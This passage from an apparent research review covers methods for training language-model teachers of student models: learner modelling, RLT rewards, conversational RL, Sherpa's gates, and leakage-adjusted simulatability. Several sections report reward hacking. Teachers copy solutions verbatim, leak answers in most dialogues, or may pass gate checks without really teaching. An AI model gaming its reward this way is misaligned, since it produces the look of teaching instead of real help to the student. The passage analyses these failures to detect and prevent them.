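$$\hat{U}(s) = \frac{1}{|P_s|}\sum_{x \in P_s}\big[\,Y(x, \{s\}) - Y(x, \varnothing)\,\big]$$

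$P_s$ is the set of tasks used to test skill $s$, and $Y$ is 1 if the student succeeds and 0 if it fails. A skill enters the library if its utility is above zero. Unlike expected utility, which predicts how much an explanation will help, this utility is measured from the student's results. The student passed three of four tasks with the inventory skill and none without it, so the skill's utility was 0.75.

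These steps repeat for several rounds. The student then works without the teacher, and a program gives it up to two skills that match the category of each new task. In the final test, Qwen3-8B passed 92% of its attempts at inventory tasks, compared with 8% before teaching.

Liu and Wu also tested a comparison teacher that saw the student's failed attempts and used the same admission test, but had no learner model or probes. It wrote a plan that checks the stock of each item separately, and its student passed none of the inventory tasks. On one task, that student made three calls to list the items and seven to check them, which used up its limit of ten calls before it had restocked anything. The student with SAT's skills finished the same task with two stock queries and one restocking call.

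### How much the learner model added

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 taught DeepSeek-V4-Flash in four runs. In each run, the student attempted each of 60 new tasks twice. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Kind of task | Untaught | Teacher without a learner model | SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | 53.13 | 62.50 | 71.88 |
| Inventory | 70.83 | 76.04 | 86.46 |
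| Arithmetic | 80.21 | 86.46 | 84.38 |
| Python programming | 92.71 | 87.50 | 94.79 |
| Chains of file operations | 78.13 | 92.71 | 94.79 |
| All tasks | 75.00 | 81.04 | 86.46 |

SAT did best overall and on every kind of task except arithmetic. Liu and Wu suggest that a student mainly needs the right formula for an arithmetic problem, so knowing how the student manages its calls is of little use. The difference on arithmetic was only two attempts out of 96, which suggests that learner modelling did not help there, but not that it did harm.

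SAT beat the comparison teacher in all four runs, by 10.0, 2.5, 0.8 and 8.3 percentage points. The smallest gap amounts to one attempt out of 120. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for the average advantage is about −2 to +12 points, so we cannot rule out from these four results alone that the learner model added nothing. The advantage over no teaching is more certain, with an interval of about 5 to 18 points.

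A longer run with 150 test tasks gave a similar result. After eight rounds, the student succeeded on 84.3% of its attempts with SAT and 80.7% with the comparison teacher, and Liu and Wu estimate the difference at between 0 and 7.7 points. The whole difference came from command-line tasks. In the sixth round, the student had missed a file in a subfolder while renaming files, and SAT's teacher wrote a skill for searching every subfolder. From then on, the student passed every renaming test, while the comparison student kept looking only in the top folder. In the three runs of the main experiment for which Liu and Wu give a breakdown, renaming made up only 6 of the 180 test tasks but more than half of SAT's advantage, so one lesson aimed at the student's mistake can largely decide such a comparison.

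The test for admitting skills to the library was also limited. Liu and Wu examined twelve SAT skills from those three runs in full, and eight had been tested on only one task before admission.

### Wrong profiles, exchanged libraries and missing parts

Liu and Wu used several controls to check whether information about the student made the difference. In one, they replaced the learner model with a false profile that the teacher could not revise. The profile described DeepSeek-V4-Flash either as a leading model with almost no weaknesses or as a tiny model that struggled with everything. Across four runs, the teachers proposed 48 skills, and none passed the admission test. The students finished with only the six generic skills that every library starts with, and averaged 75.0% with the flattering profile and 79.2% with the unflattering one.

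A badly wrong learner model was therefore worse than none, since the teacher with no profile did produce useful skills. But these profiles were extreme, and a real teacher is more likely to be only somewhat wrong about a student. Liu and Wu did not test smaller errors.

In another control, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both taught by Claude Sonnet 5 with SAT, exchanged libraries. DeepSeek scored 93.3% with its own library and 83.3% with Gemini's, while Gemini scored 93.3% with its own and 90.0% with DeepSeek's. If one library had been better overall, both students should have scored higher with it, so the exchange is good evidence that the skills fitted their students. But each skill had passed an admission test on the student it was written for. The fit could have come from that test rather than from the learner model, and Liu and Wu did not check this by exchanging the comparison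 teacher's libraries.

They also removed parts of SAT and measured how well the teacher predicted the student's successes, using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

| Version of SAT | Student's success (%) | Brier score | Comparison teacher in the same experiment (%) |
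|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.5 | 0.041 | 85.0 |
| Without probes | 83.3 | 0.036 | 73.3 |
| Without hypotheses | 83.3 | 0.180 | 80.8 |

Removing the hypotheses made the predictions much worse, while removing the probes did not. Success fell by 4.2 points in both cases, but that may mean little. Each version ran only once, and the last column shows that the score of the comparison teacher's student varied by almost 12 points even though that teacher used the same method each time.

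Learner modelling helped some students more than others. Qwen3-1.7B scored 11.7% under every condition, apparently because it could not follow the procedures. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 90.6% with either teacher, even though SAT's teacher predicted the student's results better in two of three runs. In another experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote skills from its own failures, which raised its score from 72.2% to 81.9%. With SAT and Claude as the teacher, it reached 83.3%, only one more successful attempt out of 72.

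The best way to present the skills depended on the student too. Qwen2.5-7B gained 8.3 points when it chose its own skills from a menu, but lost 14.2 points when its prompt contained the whole library. Qwen3-8B never chose any skills from the menu, but gained 15 points when a program chose for it. The right amount of help can also change as a student learns. In *AutoScaffold* (2026), a teacher revises its hints during a student's training, and shows a hint less often once the student is succeeding and the hint adds little.

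### A test of how language models choose what to teach

SAT gives the teacher an explicit model of the learner. A language model might also *mentalize* (work out what its student knows or believes) without being told to, or it might follow simpler rules that usually give good lessons. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested which it does in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?*, using a task from research on human teaching.

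The task uses a map of points joined by one-way links. A learner starts at the top, moves down to an end point and collects the reward at each point on the way. The learner knows only some of the links and takes the best route they allow. The teacher sees every link, all the rewards and the learner's route, but not which links the learner knows. It may reveal one link, and a good choice lets the learner find a better route.

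A small made-up map shows why this requires some inference. The start links to A and B, which are worth 2 points each. A links to C, worth 1 point, and D, worth 2. B links only to E, worth 3. The learner goes to A and then C, for a total of 3 points.

The learner takes the best route it knows, so it cannot know the link from A to D, which would have given it 4 points. Revealing that link is certain to add 1 point. The route through B to E is worth 5 points, so the learner must also be missing at least one of that route's two links. It might know only the first, only the second, or neither. Revealing the link from B to E adds 2 points if the learner knows only the first link, and nothing otherwise. If the three cases are equally likely, the expected gain is 2/3 of a point. The link from A to D is therefore the better one to reveal, even though the route through E is worth more.

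Harootonian and colleagues call a teacher that reasons this way Bayes-optimal. For a link $x$ and a route $z$, its utility is

$$U(x; z) = \sum_{K} P(K \mid z)\,\big[\,V(K \cup \{x\}) - V(K)\,\big]$$

$K$ is a set of links that the learner might know, and $P(K \mid z)$ is the probability of that set given the route. $V(K)$ is the value of the best route from the start that uses only those links. The bracket is the gain from learning $x$, and the sum averages this gain over the sets of links the learner might know.

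The simplest alternative is the reward heuristic, which adds up the rewards at the two ends of a link. It scores the link from B to E at 5 and the link from A to D at 4, so it picks the worse lesson. Other alternatives favor links near the bottom of the map, or value a link by the routes that pass through it, regardless of what the learner knows. A weakened Bayesian teacher considers every set of links that makes the learner's route possible, but does not assume that the learner took its best option. In the small map, it gives both links a utility of 0.375, so it cannot choose between them without that assumption.

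To compare these accounts with a real teacher's choices, the researchers turn each account's utilities into probabilities:

$$P(e) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,U(e))}{\sum_{e'}\exp(\beta\,U(e'))}$$

Here $e$ is the link chosen and $e'$ runs over all the links. A larger $\beta$ means the teacher picks the highest-scoring link more consistently. The researchers fit $\beta$ to each teacher's choices, then find which account gives those choices the highest probability, with a penalty for accounts that have more adjustable parameters.

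### What the models did

Harootonian and colleagues tested models from several companies, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 20 maps and their mirror images. The Bayes-optimal teacher best accounted for most models' choices, though the results were more mixed for Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Most models also tended to do worse on maps that people found harder.

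People vary more in how they teach. *Mentalizing and heuristics as distinct cognitive strategies in human teaching*, the study that introduced the task, found that some participants seemed to reason about what the learner knew, while others seemed to use mental shortcuts. An extra exercise that led people to think about the learner's knowledge increased the first kind of teaching.

Harootonian and colleagues gave language models the same exercise. They ran each model many times from scratch, each time with 15 practice trials that reused five maps and their mirror images. In some runs, the model first marked three links that the learner probably did not know and then chose one to teach. In others, it marked three links to high-reward points, and in the rest it did no exercise. Every run ended with five new maps on which the reward heuristic leads to bad advice, and the model did these without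 the exercise.

The models mostly marked sensible links, but marking unknown links did not reliably improve their later teaching. Some models taught worse after an exercise, most clearly after the one about rewards. In some cases the decline already appeared during practice, while the model's own marks were still in its prompt.

The marking exercise may not have helped the models much because most already chose well, which left little to improve. People may avoid reasoning about a learner because it takes effort, and the exercise reduces that effort, but effort may not deter a language model in the same way. The models may also have treated the marking as a separate task and ignored the result when they chose a link. And a list of unknown links is only part of what a teacher needs, because many of those links would not give the learner a better route.

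### Behaving as if it models the learner

A good fit to the Bayes-optimal formula describes a model's choices but not how it made them. In the small map, a teacher could follow the rule "find the last place where the learner had a choice, and reveal the best link it did not take". The teacher would then reveal the link from A to D without considering what the learner knows. Harootonian and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could have learned a more elaborate shortcut of this kind, which would match the formula on most maps.

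Researchers who study teaching in people and other animals have a similar debate. Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023) describe in *The cultural evolution of teaching* a view that human teaching is an instinct centred on reading other minds. Lomas, Psychogiou and colleagues (2026) object in *The Cognitive Foundations of Teaching* that such accounts confuse what teaching achieves with how the teacher achieves it, since fairly simple rules can also help others learn.

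Unusual learners could help distinguish the two possibilities. Suppose the teacher knows that a learner always turns left, whatever the rewards. The teacher then can't infer whether the learner knows the link from A to D from the fact that it didn't take it. A teacher that reasons about the learner should take this into account, while one that follows the shortcut would make the same choice as before. Harootonian and colleagues propose tests with unfamiliar learners and with maps designed to defeat shortcuts, but have not yet run them.

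Liu and Wu's false profiles come closer to such a test, because they changed the teacher's information about the student while the student stayed the same. The teacher's predictions became much worse, and its skills stopped passing the admission test. With the profile of a tiny model, the Brier score rose to about 0.75, far worse than guessing. A description of the student can therefore change what a teacher predicts and writes. But Liu and Wu supplied that description in the prompt, so the result does not show whether a language model forms one without being asked.

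## Training the teacher on the student's results

Liu and Wu's teacher tested each skill on its student before keeping it, but the results never changed the teacher's weights. Reinforcement learning can use such results to train the teacher. The teacher writes several explanations of the same question, a student reads each one, and a program scores what the student then does. Training makes the teacher more likely to write the higher-scoring explanations and less likely to write the others.

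The most direct way to score an explanation would be to measure how much a student improves by training on it. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) defines such a reward, called learning progress, as the student's performance after its weights change minus its performance before. With a language model, that would mean fine-tuning a copy of the student for every explanation the teacher tries, which may be more than 100,000. The methods below leave the student's weights unchanged and measure what it does with the explanation in its prompt.

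### A teacher that already has the solution

In ordinary reinforcement learning on math problems, a model is rewarded only for a correct answer, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, avoid this problem by giving the teacher both the question and its solution. Their Reinforcement-Learned Teacher (RLT) only has to write the reasoning that connects the two. A new student then trains on this reasoning, as in ordinary distillation.

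The reward has two parts, and both use the probabilities of a student whose weights stay fixed. For a question $x$, an explanation $r$ and a solution $y$, the student's log probability for token $j$ of the solution is

$$\ell_j = \log P_S(y_j \mid x, r, y_{<j})$$

The second part compares the two models' predictions for each token $t$ of the explanation:

$$d_t = \sum_{v} P_T(v \mid x, y, r_{<t})\,\log\frac{P_T(v \mid x, y, r_{<t})}{P_S(v \mid x, r_{<t})}$$

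Here $v$ runs over every possible next token. The teacher predicts with the solution in view, while the student has only the question and the explanation so far. This divergence is zero when their predictions match, and it is large when the teacher expects a token that the student finds very unlikely. The full reward is

$$R = \big[\operatorname{avg}_j \ell_j + \alpha \min_j \ell_j\big] - \lambda\,\big[\operatorname{avg}_t d_t + \alpha \max_t d_t\big]$$

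with $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. The minimum and maximum give extra weight to the single worst token, which an average over a long text would hide.

The average in the first bracket is the negative logarithm of the perplexity that Yan and colleagues use to measure rationale difficulty, so it too rewards stating the answer. Suppose, as before, that a student gives "5" a probability of 0.1 after reading the toothpaste problem, and 0.8 after an explanation that spells out the children's share. A second explanation, consisting of the words "The answer is 5", raises the probability to 0.99.

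| Explanation | Probability of "5" | First term | Average divergence | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The answer is 5" | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.58 | −1.74 |
| The children's share, step by step | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.52 |

The first term alone favors the bare answer. The divergence reverses the order. A teacher that has the solution is certain of the token "5", but the student gives it a probability of only 0.1, so the divergence there is log(1/0.1), or 2.3. Averaged over four tokens, that is 0.58. (The divergence of 0.10 for the other explanation is invented, and the table leaves out the small $\alpha$ terms.)

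There is also a more general reason to penalize implausible steps. A student that has finished training must write its own reasoning, so an explanation is of little use if the student would never produce anything like it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, derive an inequality that makes this precise:

$$\log \sum_{r} P_S(r \mid x)\,P_S(y \mid x, r) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim P_T}\big[\log P_S(y \mid x, r)\big] - D\big(P_T(r \mid x, y)\,\|\,P_S(r \mid x)\big)$$

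The left side is the log of the student's chance of reaching the answer when it reasons from the question on its own. The right side combines the student's log probability of the answer after reading the teacher's reasoning with the divergence $D$ between the two models' distributions over whole explanations. Raising the right side raises the guaranteed minimum on the left. The RLT reward uses the same two terms, but it averages over tokens and triples the weight of the divergence, so it is not a bound.

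The penalty may also discourage useful steps. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, argues that selecting reasoning steps to which the student already assigns high probability discards the teacher's most valuable ones, such as an unobvious way to break up a problem. In the toothpaste example, the student that misreads "each" needs the step "1 + 1 = 2 grams" but would assign it a low probability. The first term can make up for the penalty if the step helps enough.

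### Results at equal data

Cetin and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights as the teacher. Another model of the same size served as the student and scored the teacher's explanations. Over 125 updates, the teacher wrote about 128,000 explanations, in groups of 64 for the same question, and training compared each explanation's reward with its group's average. The trained teacher then explained about 17,000 math and coding problems.

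The comparison dataset, Bespoke, already existed and had the same problems and solutions, but its reasoning came from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Another model had cleaned up R1's text, but the students received the RLT's text unedited. The table gives the students' average score on 500 competition math problems, the 2024 AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

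| Training data | 7-billion-weight student (%) | 32-billion-weight student (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.17 | 53.23 |
| R1's reasoning, 1,000 problems | 42.37 | 65.60 |
| RLT's explanations, 1,000 problems | 47.43 | 71.37 |
| R1's reasoning, 17,000 problems | 46.60 | 71.47 |
| RLT's explanations, 17,000 problems | 49.50 | 73.23 |

Such a small teacher did at least as well as R1, which is striking, but the margins on the full dataset are thin. For the larger student, the difference between 73.23 and 71.47 is about six more correct answers out of more than 700, one of them on the 30-question AIME. For the smaller student, it is about 14 answers, mostly in science. The advantage is larger with 1,000 problems. "Equal data" means the same problems, since the RLT's explanations were 39% longer on average.

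The RLT also depended partly on R1. Before reinforcement learning, it trained briefly on examples of R1's reasoning to learn the format, and the student that scored it had already been fine-tuned on the Bespoke dataset.

Removing parts of the reward shows what each part does. Without the divergence penalty, the teacher learned to copy the solution. For a programming problem about how many sheets of paper are needed to print a number of pages double-sided, its "reasoning" was the solution text repeated word for word. Students trained on this teacher's output averaged 34.10%, which is worse than with no training. Without the minimum and maximum, the explanations grew to almost twice the length of R1's, because adding easy sentences makes a difficult step count for less. On the printing problem, the teacher repeatedly checked the same formula. Students trained on these longer explanations still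 averaged 47.43%.

Like rationale difficulty, the reward is measured with the explanation in the student's prompt, but the benefit appears only after fine-tuning. Cetin and colleagues tested whether the reward predicts this benefit. Before the teacher's reinforcement learning, they had it write 16 explanations of every problem and ranked each set by reward. They made one dataset from the top-ranked explanations, another from the second-ranked and so on, and trained a student on each. The correlation between rank and student performance was above 0.89.

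That is good evidence that the reward can pick out useful explanations from a teacher that has not been trained to maximize it. Training can break the link between high reward and usefulness, as it did when the teacher had only the first term to maximize. The main check on whether the link holds under the full reward is the score of 49.50%. The top-ranked explanations from before reinforcement learning already gave 90% of the gain that R1's reasoning gave, so much of the method's success may come from giving the teacher the solution and choosing well among several attempts.

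Cetin and colleagues also trained a teacher of the same size to answer correctly, and its students did much worse than the RLT's. They averaged 38.60%, or 43.93% when GPT-4.1 mini had tidied the reasoning, while the RLT's students averaged 50.53%. Each student also had some reinforcement learning of its own after distillation. The two teachers differed both in their reward and in whether they saw the solution, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

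The results also don't show that the explanations suit one student in particular. The reward came from a 7-billion-parameter student, but a student more than four times larger also benefited. The reward may favor explanations that many models can follow.

### Rewarding a conversation

An RLT writes one explanation and gets no reply. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, train a teacher through whole conversations with a student, using a method known as PedagogicalRL. After the conversation, the student tries the same problem several times with the dialogue still in its prompt. The reward is

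$$R = \text{share of correct attempts} - \lambda\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge rejects the dialogue}]$$

The judges are prompts to another language model, which checks whether the teacher revealed the solution or taught unhelpfully. The table compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter teacher trained with different penalties.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Rise in the student's solve rate (points) | Dialogues that leak the solution (%) |
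|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5 |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1 |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6 |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4 |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1 |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4 |

With no penalty for revealing the solution, the teacher gives it away in nine dialogues out of ten. A larger penalty generally makes this less frequent but also lowers the student's success, though neither effect is smooth, so someone has to choose how much success to give up for fewer revealed solutions.

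### Sherpa's gates

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SHERPA*, reward only the student's improvement and put the other requirements into the student. Their objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(x, z, C_H) - p(x, z, C_0)\,\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the teacher's weights, $z$ is the kind of help the student prefers, $C_H$ is the conversation the student has in its prompt after $H$ turns, and $C_0$ is an empty one. The function $p$ is the student's probability of solving problem $x$. This is the gain from the start of the report, with student accuracy as the score. The student's weights never change, so the second term is fixed and the teacher can only raise the first.

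In each episode, the teacher, Qwen3-8B, first solves the problem privately and keeps its draft. It then tutors the student, Qwen3-1.7B, for up to ten turns. Finally, the student attempts the problem eight times with the conversation in its prompt and eight times without it, and the teacher's reward is the difference in accuracy. Unlike Liu and Wu's teacher, this one keeps no written profile of the student and relies only on the student's replies.

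Every message from the teacher must pass two gates before the student sees it. In the *guidance gate*, a language model checks whether the message contains the gold answer or a calculation that equals it. On the toothpaste problem, it would allow "the family uses 21 grams a day" and block "105 / 21". If it followed its instructions literally, it would also block "the parents use 3 + 2 = 5 grams", because that harmless sum happens to equal the answer.

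The *adaptive gate* enforces the student's preference. One kind of student accepts a message only if it identifies something right or wrong in the student's last attempt and explains why. Five other kinds require, respectively, the current subgoal, a comparison of two approaches, the reason a step is valid, exactly one worked step, or an independent check of a result. A seventh kind has no preference and uses only the guidance gate.

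If a message fails, the student never sees it. The teacher gets a scripted complaint instead, such as a request to do one step and then stop. Rejected turns also receive no share of the reward.

Xu and colleagues use gates because describing a preference in the student's prompt did not work. The students learned about as well from a mismatched teaching style as from the one described. When the style was mismatched, only 29% of their replies contained the required complaint and nothing else, and the students often continued solving the problem.

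The teacher trained on 759 competition math problems with four kinds of student: no preference, last attempt, subgoals and comparison. The test used 528 other problems and all seven kinds of student.

| Teacher | Student accuracy, average over seven kinds (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 48.6 |
| Sherpa, trained only on students with no preference | 52.0 |
| PedagogicalRL, same base model | 52.7 |
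| Sherpa, trained only on students who want subgoals | 68.2 |
| Sherpa, trained on four kinds of student | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, untrained | 70.1 |

Two more training runs gave similar results, and the three averaged 68.9%. After training, the small teacher performed as well as a much stronger general model. The benefit of variety is less clear than the jump from 52.0% to 69.0% suggests, because training on the subgoal preference alone did almost as well. Training on the last-attempt preference alone gave 61.2%, and training on the comparison preference alone gave 59.6%.

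### Teaching better or passing the gates

A blocked message cannot help the student, so a teacher could raise these scores just by learning what the gates accept. Xu and colleagues report how many messages passed both gates, which allows a rough check of this. The table compares the untrained teacher with the one trained on four kinds of student.

| Student's preference | Messages passing, untrained (%) | Messages passing, trained (%) | Accuracy, untrained (%) | Accuracy, trained (%) |
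|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 82.5 | 53.2 | 76.2 |
| Last attempt | 53.3 | 81.4 | 50.7 | 78.2 |
| Subgoals | 44.4 | 57.3 | 48.4 | 72.7 |
| Comparison | 24.5 | 36.1 | 44.1 | 60.7 |
| Reasons (not in training) | 38.5 | 60.9 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| One step (not in training) | 25.7 | 21.3 | 47.8 | 51.8 |
| Independent check (not in training) | 43.0 | 62.6 | 41.5 | 66.4 |

The student with no preference (first row) gained 23 points, more than the average of about 20, even though the share of messages that reached it did not rise. Getting more messages through the gate therefore cannot be the main explanation for the gains. It still matters for some students. The student with a preference for a single worked step received only a fifth of the trained teacher's messages and gained 4 points.

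Individual messages also became more useful with training. When Xu and colleagues stopped each conversation after the first accepted message and the student's reply, the untrained teacher's message raised accuracy by 4.1 points and the trained teacher's by 24.7. In full conversations, the trained teacher had fewer messages accepted, an average of 1.4 compared with the untrained teacher's 2.6, but its students still did better.

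The training ablations support the same conclusion. Subtracting 0.25 from the reward for each gate failure left accuracy at 69.1%, and subtracting 0.5 lowered it to 57.5%. After 500 of the 1,500 updates, a version that also credited rejected turns had reached 58.6%, close to the standard version's 59.5%.

It is less clear what the trained teacher learned to put in its messages. The guidance gate forbids only the final answer, so a message can pass even if it works through everything except the last line. Xu and colleagues count accepted messages but do not measure how much of the solution each one contains. Some of the improvement could come from fuller worked solutions, which would help a weak student regardless of its preference.

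Oddly, students with no preference reached 63.1% accuracy with the teacher trained only on such students, but 76.2% with the teacher trained on four kinds of student. The adaptive gates may have forced the second teacher to write more substantial explanations, which then helped everyone. The scripted complaints also say fairly openly what help the student wants, so the setup tests whether a teacher follows a request more than whether it can infer an unspoken need.

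With the same gates but different students, the trained teacher beat the untrained one by 16 percentage points when teaching Llama 3.1 8B (53.5% against 37.5%) and by 7 points when teaching a much weaker Gemma model. PedagogicalRL's teacher did barely better than the untrained one with either student.

Two further tests used no gates. On MathTutorBench, a scoring model compares a tutor's replies with those of human teachers. The untrained teacher won 52.5% of these comparisons, the one trained on students with no preference won 73.4%, and the one trained on four kinds of student won 79.2%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on the adaptive gates. Training also lowered the score for locating a student's first mistake on the same benchmark, from 37.1% to 30.3%.

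In the other test, 96 high school teachers compared replies from the untrained and trained models. They preferred the trained model's reply in 728 of 960 judgments and the untrained model's in 187, with 45 ties. They favored the trained model about as strongly for two kinds of request that had not appeared in training. Each student message included an explicit request for a particular kind of help, and the replies were not tested on human students, so the study supports the claim that the trained model follows teaching requests better.

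### Two defenses against leakage

RLT and Sherpa both have to stop a teacher from earning its reward by giving away the answer. RLT allows the teacher to state the answer but lowers the reward whenever the explanation takes a step that the student would not expect from the question. An unexplained answer is the extreme case. Sherpa's guidance gate checks only whether the teacher has revealed the final answer, regardless of how much it has revealed of the steps leading to it.

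The final tests also differ. An RLT's students face new questions without any explanation, so leaking answers doesn't help the teacher there. The copying teacher scored very well on the first term of its reward, but its students' results revealed the problem. Sherpa's students retake the problem they have just discussed, with the accepted conversation in front of them. The 69% therefore measures how well they can finish that problem with help, not whether they could solve a similar one.

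Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, change the test to close this gap. After a conversation, the student gets a variant of the problem with different numbers or a different story, and a program hides everything the teacher wrote, leaving only the student's own messages in the prompt. The paper combines this test with gates that penalize false statements and giving away the solution.

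The researchers expected the new test to reduce leakage, but it was not enough by itself. A teacher with 4 billion weights gave away the solution in 61% of conversations without the gates and 31% with them. The student's measured gain was nearly the same, at 23% and 25% of the possible improvement, respectively. A student can copy a revealed solution into its own messages and adapt it to the variant, so giving the solution away no longer raised the teacher's reward, but it didn't lower it either. Each version was trained only once, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

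## Training a student to predict its teacher

Macina and colleagues hide the teacher's text before the final test, an idea on which Pruthi and colleagues had already built their 2020 framework. In that framework, the student has to reproduce the teacher's answers instead of the gold ones. Pruthi and colleagues wanted a fair way to compare methods for explaining a classifier, because these methods disagreed badly. They examined seven methods, each of which picks out the words that supposedly drove the classifier's decision on a text. When each method selected its top 10% of words, any two selections shared between 11% and 49% of their words, compared with about 10% for two random selections.

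### Two students and one difference

The teacher labels a set of texts. One student, $S_0$, trains on the texts and the teacher's labels. Another student of the same design, $S_e$, trains on the same texts and labels plus the teacher's explanation of each label. Both then label new texts without seeing any explanations, and the explanations are worth the difference between the students' simulation accuracies:

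$$\text{value}(e) = A(S_e, T) - A(S_0, T)$$

Here $A(S, T)$ is the share of new texts on which student $S$ gives the same label as the teacher $T$.

In the main experiment, the teacher was BERT-base, an early language model from Google, fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. It labeled 93.5% of its test reviews correctly. The students' reviews all came from that test set, so the labels they learned from included the teacher's mistakes. Every explanation highlighted 10% of a review's words, so no method could gain an advantage by highlighting more.

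### Learning from highlighted words

A classifier has no built-in way to use highlighted words, so Pruthi and colleagues tried two methods of training it with them.

The first is attention regularisation. When a model like BERT classifies a text, it gives each word an attention weight, which controls how much that word contributes to the model's summary of the text. The weights add up to 1. Attention regularisation adds a penalty to the student's loss when its attention differs from the teacher's highlights:

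$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log P_S(t_i \mid x_i) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i \sum_j \alpha^{\text{exp}}_{ij}\log\frac{\alpha^{\text{exp}}_{ij}}{\alpha^{S}_{ij}}$$

The first term trains the student to give the teacher's label $t_i$. The second penalizes the difference between $\alpha^{S}_{ij}$, the student's attention to word $j$ of text $i$, and a target $\alpha^{\text{exp}}_{ij}$, which is divided equally among the highlighted words and is almost zero elsewhere. For example, if a ten-word review has two highlighted words, "poorly acted", each has a target of 0.5. A student that spreads its attention evenly gives each word 0.1, so the penalty is log(0.5/0.1), or 1.6. If it gives each highlighted word 0.4 instead, the penalty falls to 0.2.

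The second way gives the student another task, predicting which words the teacher highlighted:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \big[\log P_S(t_i \mid x_i) + \log P_S(e_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

where $e_i$ marks each word as highlighted or not. As in Hsieh and colleagues' two-task scheme, the same weights serve both tasks, so learning where the evidence lies may help the student judge the review.

Pruthi and colleagues first checked that students could learn from good explanations. They used film reviews in which people had highlighted the passages that supported the verdict. Because people were the teachers, their labels were also the gold answers, so simulation accuracy here is the same as student accuracy. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised the student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. With 1,200 reviews the gain was smaller, from 81.1% to 84.0%. The second task did not help with 600 reviews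 and added 1.4 points with 1,200.

They then removed each human highlight with a probability that they varied between 0 and 1. The more highlights they removed, the worse the student did, with a correlation of −0.72. This shows that the measure responds to missing evidence. Pruthi and colleagues admit that this is a simple notion of quality, and the experiment doesn't test highlights that are plausible but wrong.

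The framework also worked on questions about a passage, where an explanation links phrases that refer to the same thing, such as "mabel" in a question about a cartoon's voice actor and "Mabel Pines" in the passage. A version of attention regularisation that encouraged the student to connect these phrases raised its score by 8.4 points with 500 human-annotated examples and by 5 points with 2,500. When a model supplied the answers and links instead, the gain was 7.9 points with 250 examples and disappeared with 16,000.

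### Why a code fails the test

In the leaking code described earlier, the teacher highlights the first word of a review for one verdict and the second word for the other. The student gets no highlights at test time, so it must judge the review from its text. Training with the code doesn't help it do this, because the highlights depend only on the teacher's label, which both students already had during training. A highlight on "poorly acted" would give the student information about the review that the label doesn't.

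Pruthi and colleagues tested a longer version of the code, which highlights the first tenth of the words in a positive review and the next tenth in a negative one. The table compares this version with other explanations when the student is also BERT-base. These results are from 2020, and all the models were small by current standards.

| Explanation | 1,000 reviews, attention regularisation (%) | 2,000 reviews, attention regularisation (%) | 4,000 reviews, second task (%) | 8,000 reviews, second task (%) |
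|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 94.5 |
| Trivial code | 82.8 | 88.3 | 93.4 | 93.8 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 96.6 |

LIME alters a text many times and fits a simple model to the changes in the teacher's output. Integrated gradients adds up the effect of each word as the input changes gradually from a blank reference to the real text. The attention method highlights the words with the highest attention weights in the teacher.

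With 1,000 reviews, the code lowered the student's score by almost 9 points, because attention regularisation trained the student to attend to the opening of every review, regardless of content. Attention explanations raised the score by 2.4 points. Without explanations, the student needed about 4,000 reviews to reach the same level.

Attention explanations also ranked first with the second task, and they helped a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that in this version had no attention to regularise. With 8,000 reviews, they raised the BiLSTM's simulation accuracy from 85.1% to 88.3%, compared with 86.4% for random words. Pruthi and colleagues use these results to answer the concern that attention explanations did best because attention regularisation suits them. Their answer is reasonable, although the improvement from random words shows that part of the gain did not depend on where the highlights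 were.

### Adjusting for leakage instead

Hase and colleagues let the observer see the explanation during the test, then try to correct the score. Their observer is a small T5 model trained to predict another model's answers. During training they sometimes hide the question or the explanation so they can later test the observer with either one alone.

For question $i$, let $o_i(x,e)$ be 1 if the observer predicts the model's answer from the question and explanation together, and 0 if it does not. Let $o_i(x)$ and $o_i(e)$ be the same for the question alone and the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if $o_i(e) = 1$. The leakage-adjusted simulatability, or LAS, is

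$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,o_i(e)=k}\big[o_i(x,e) - o_i(x)\big], \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\big)$$

where $n_1$ is the number of leaking explanations and $n_0$ the number of others. The score is the average gain in each group, with equal weight for the two groups however large they are.

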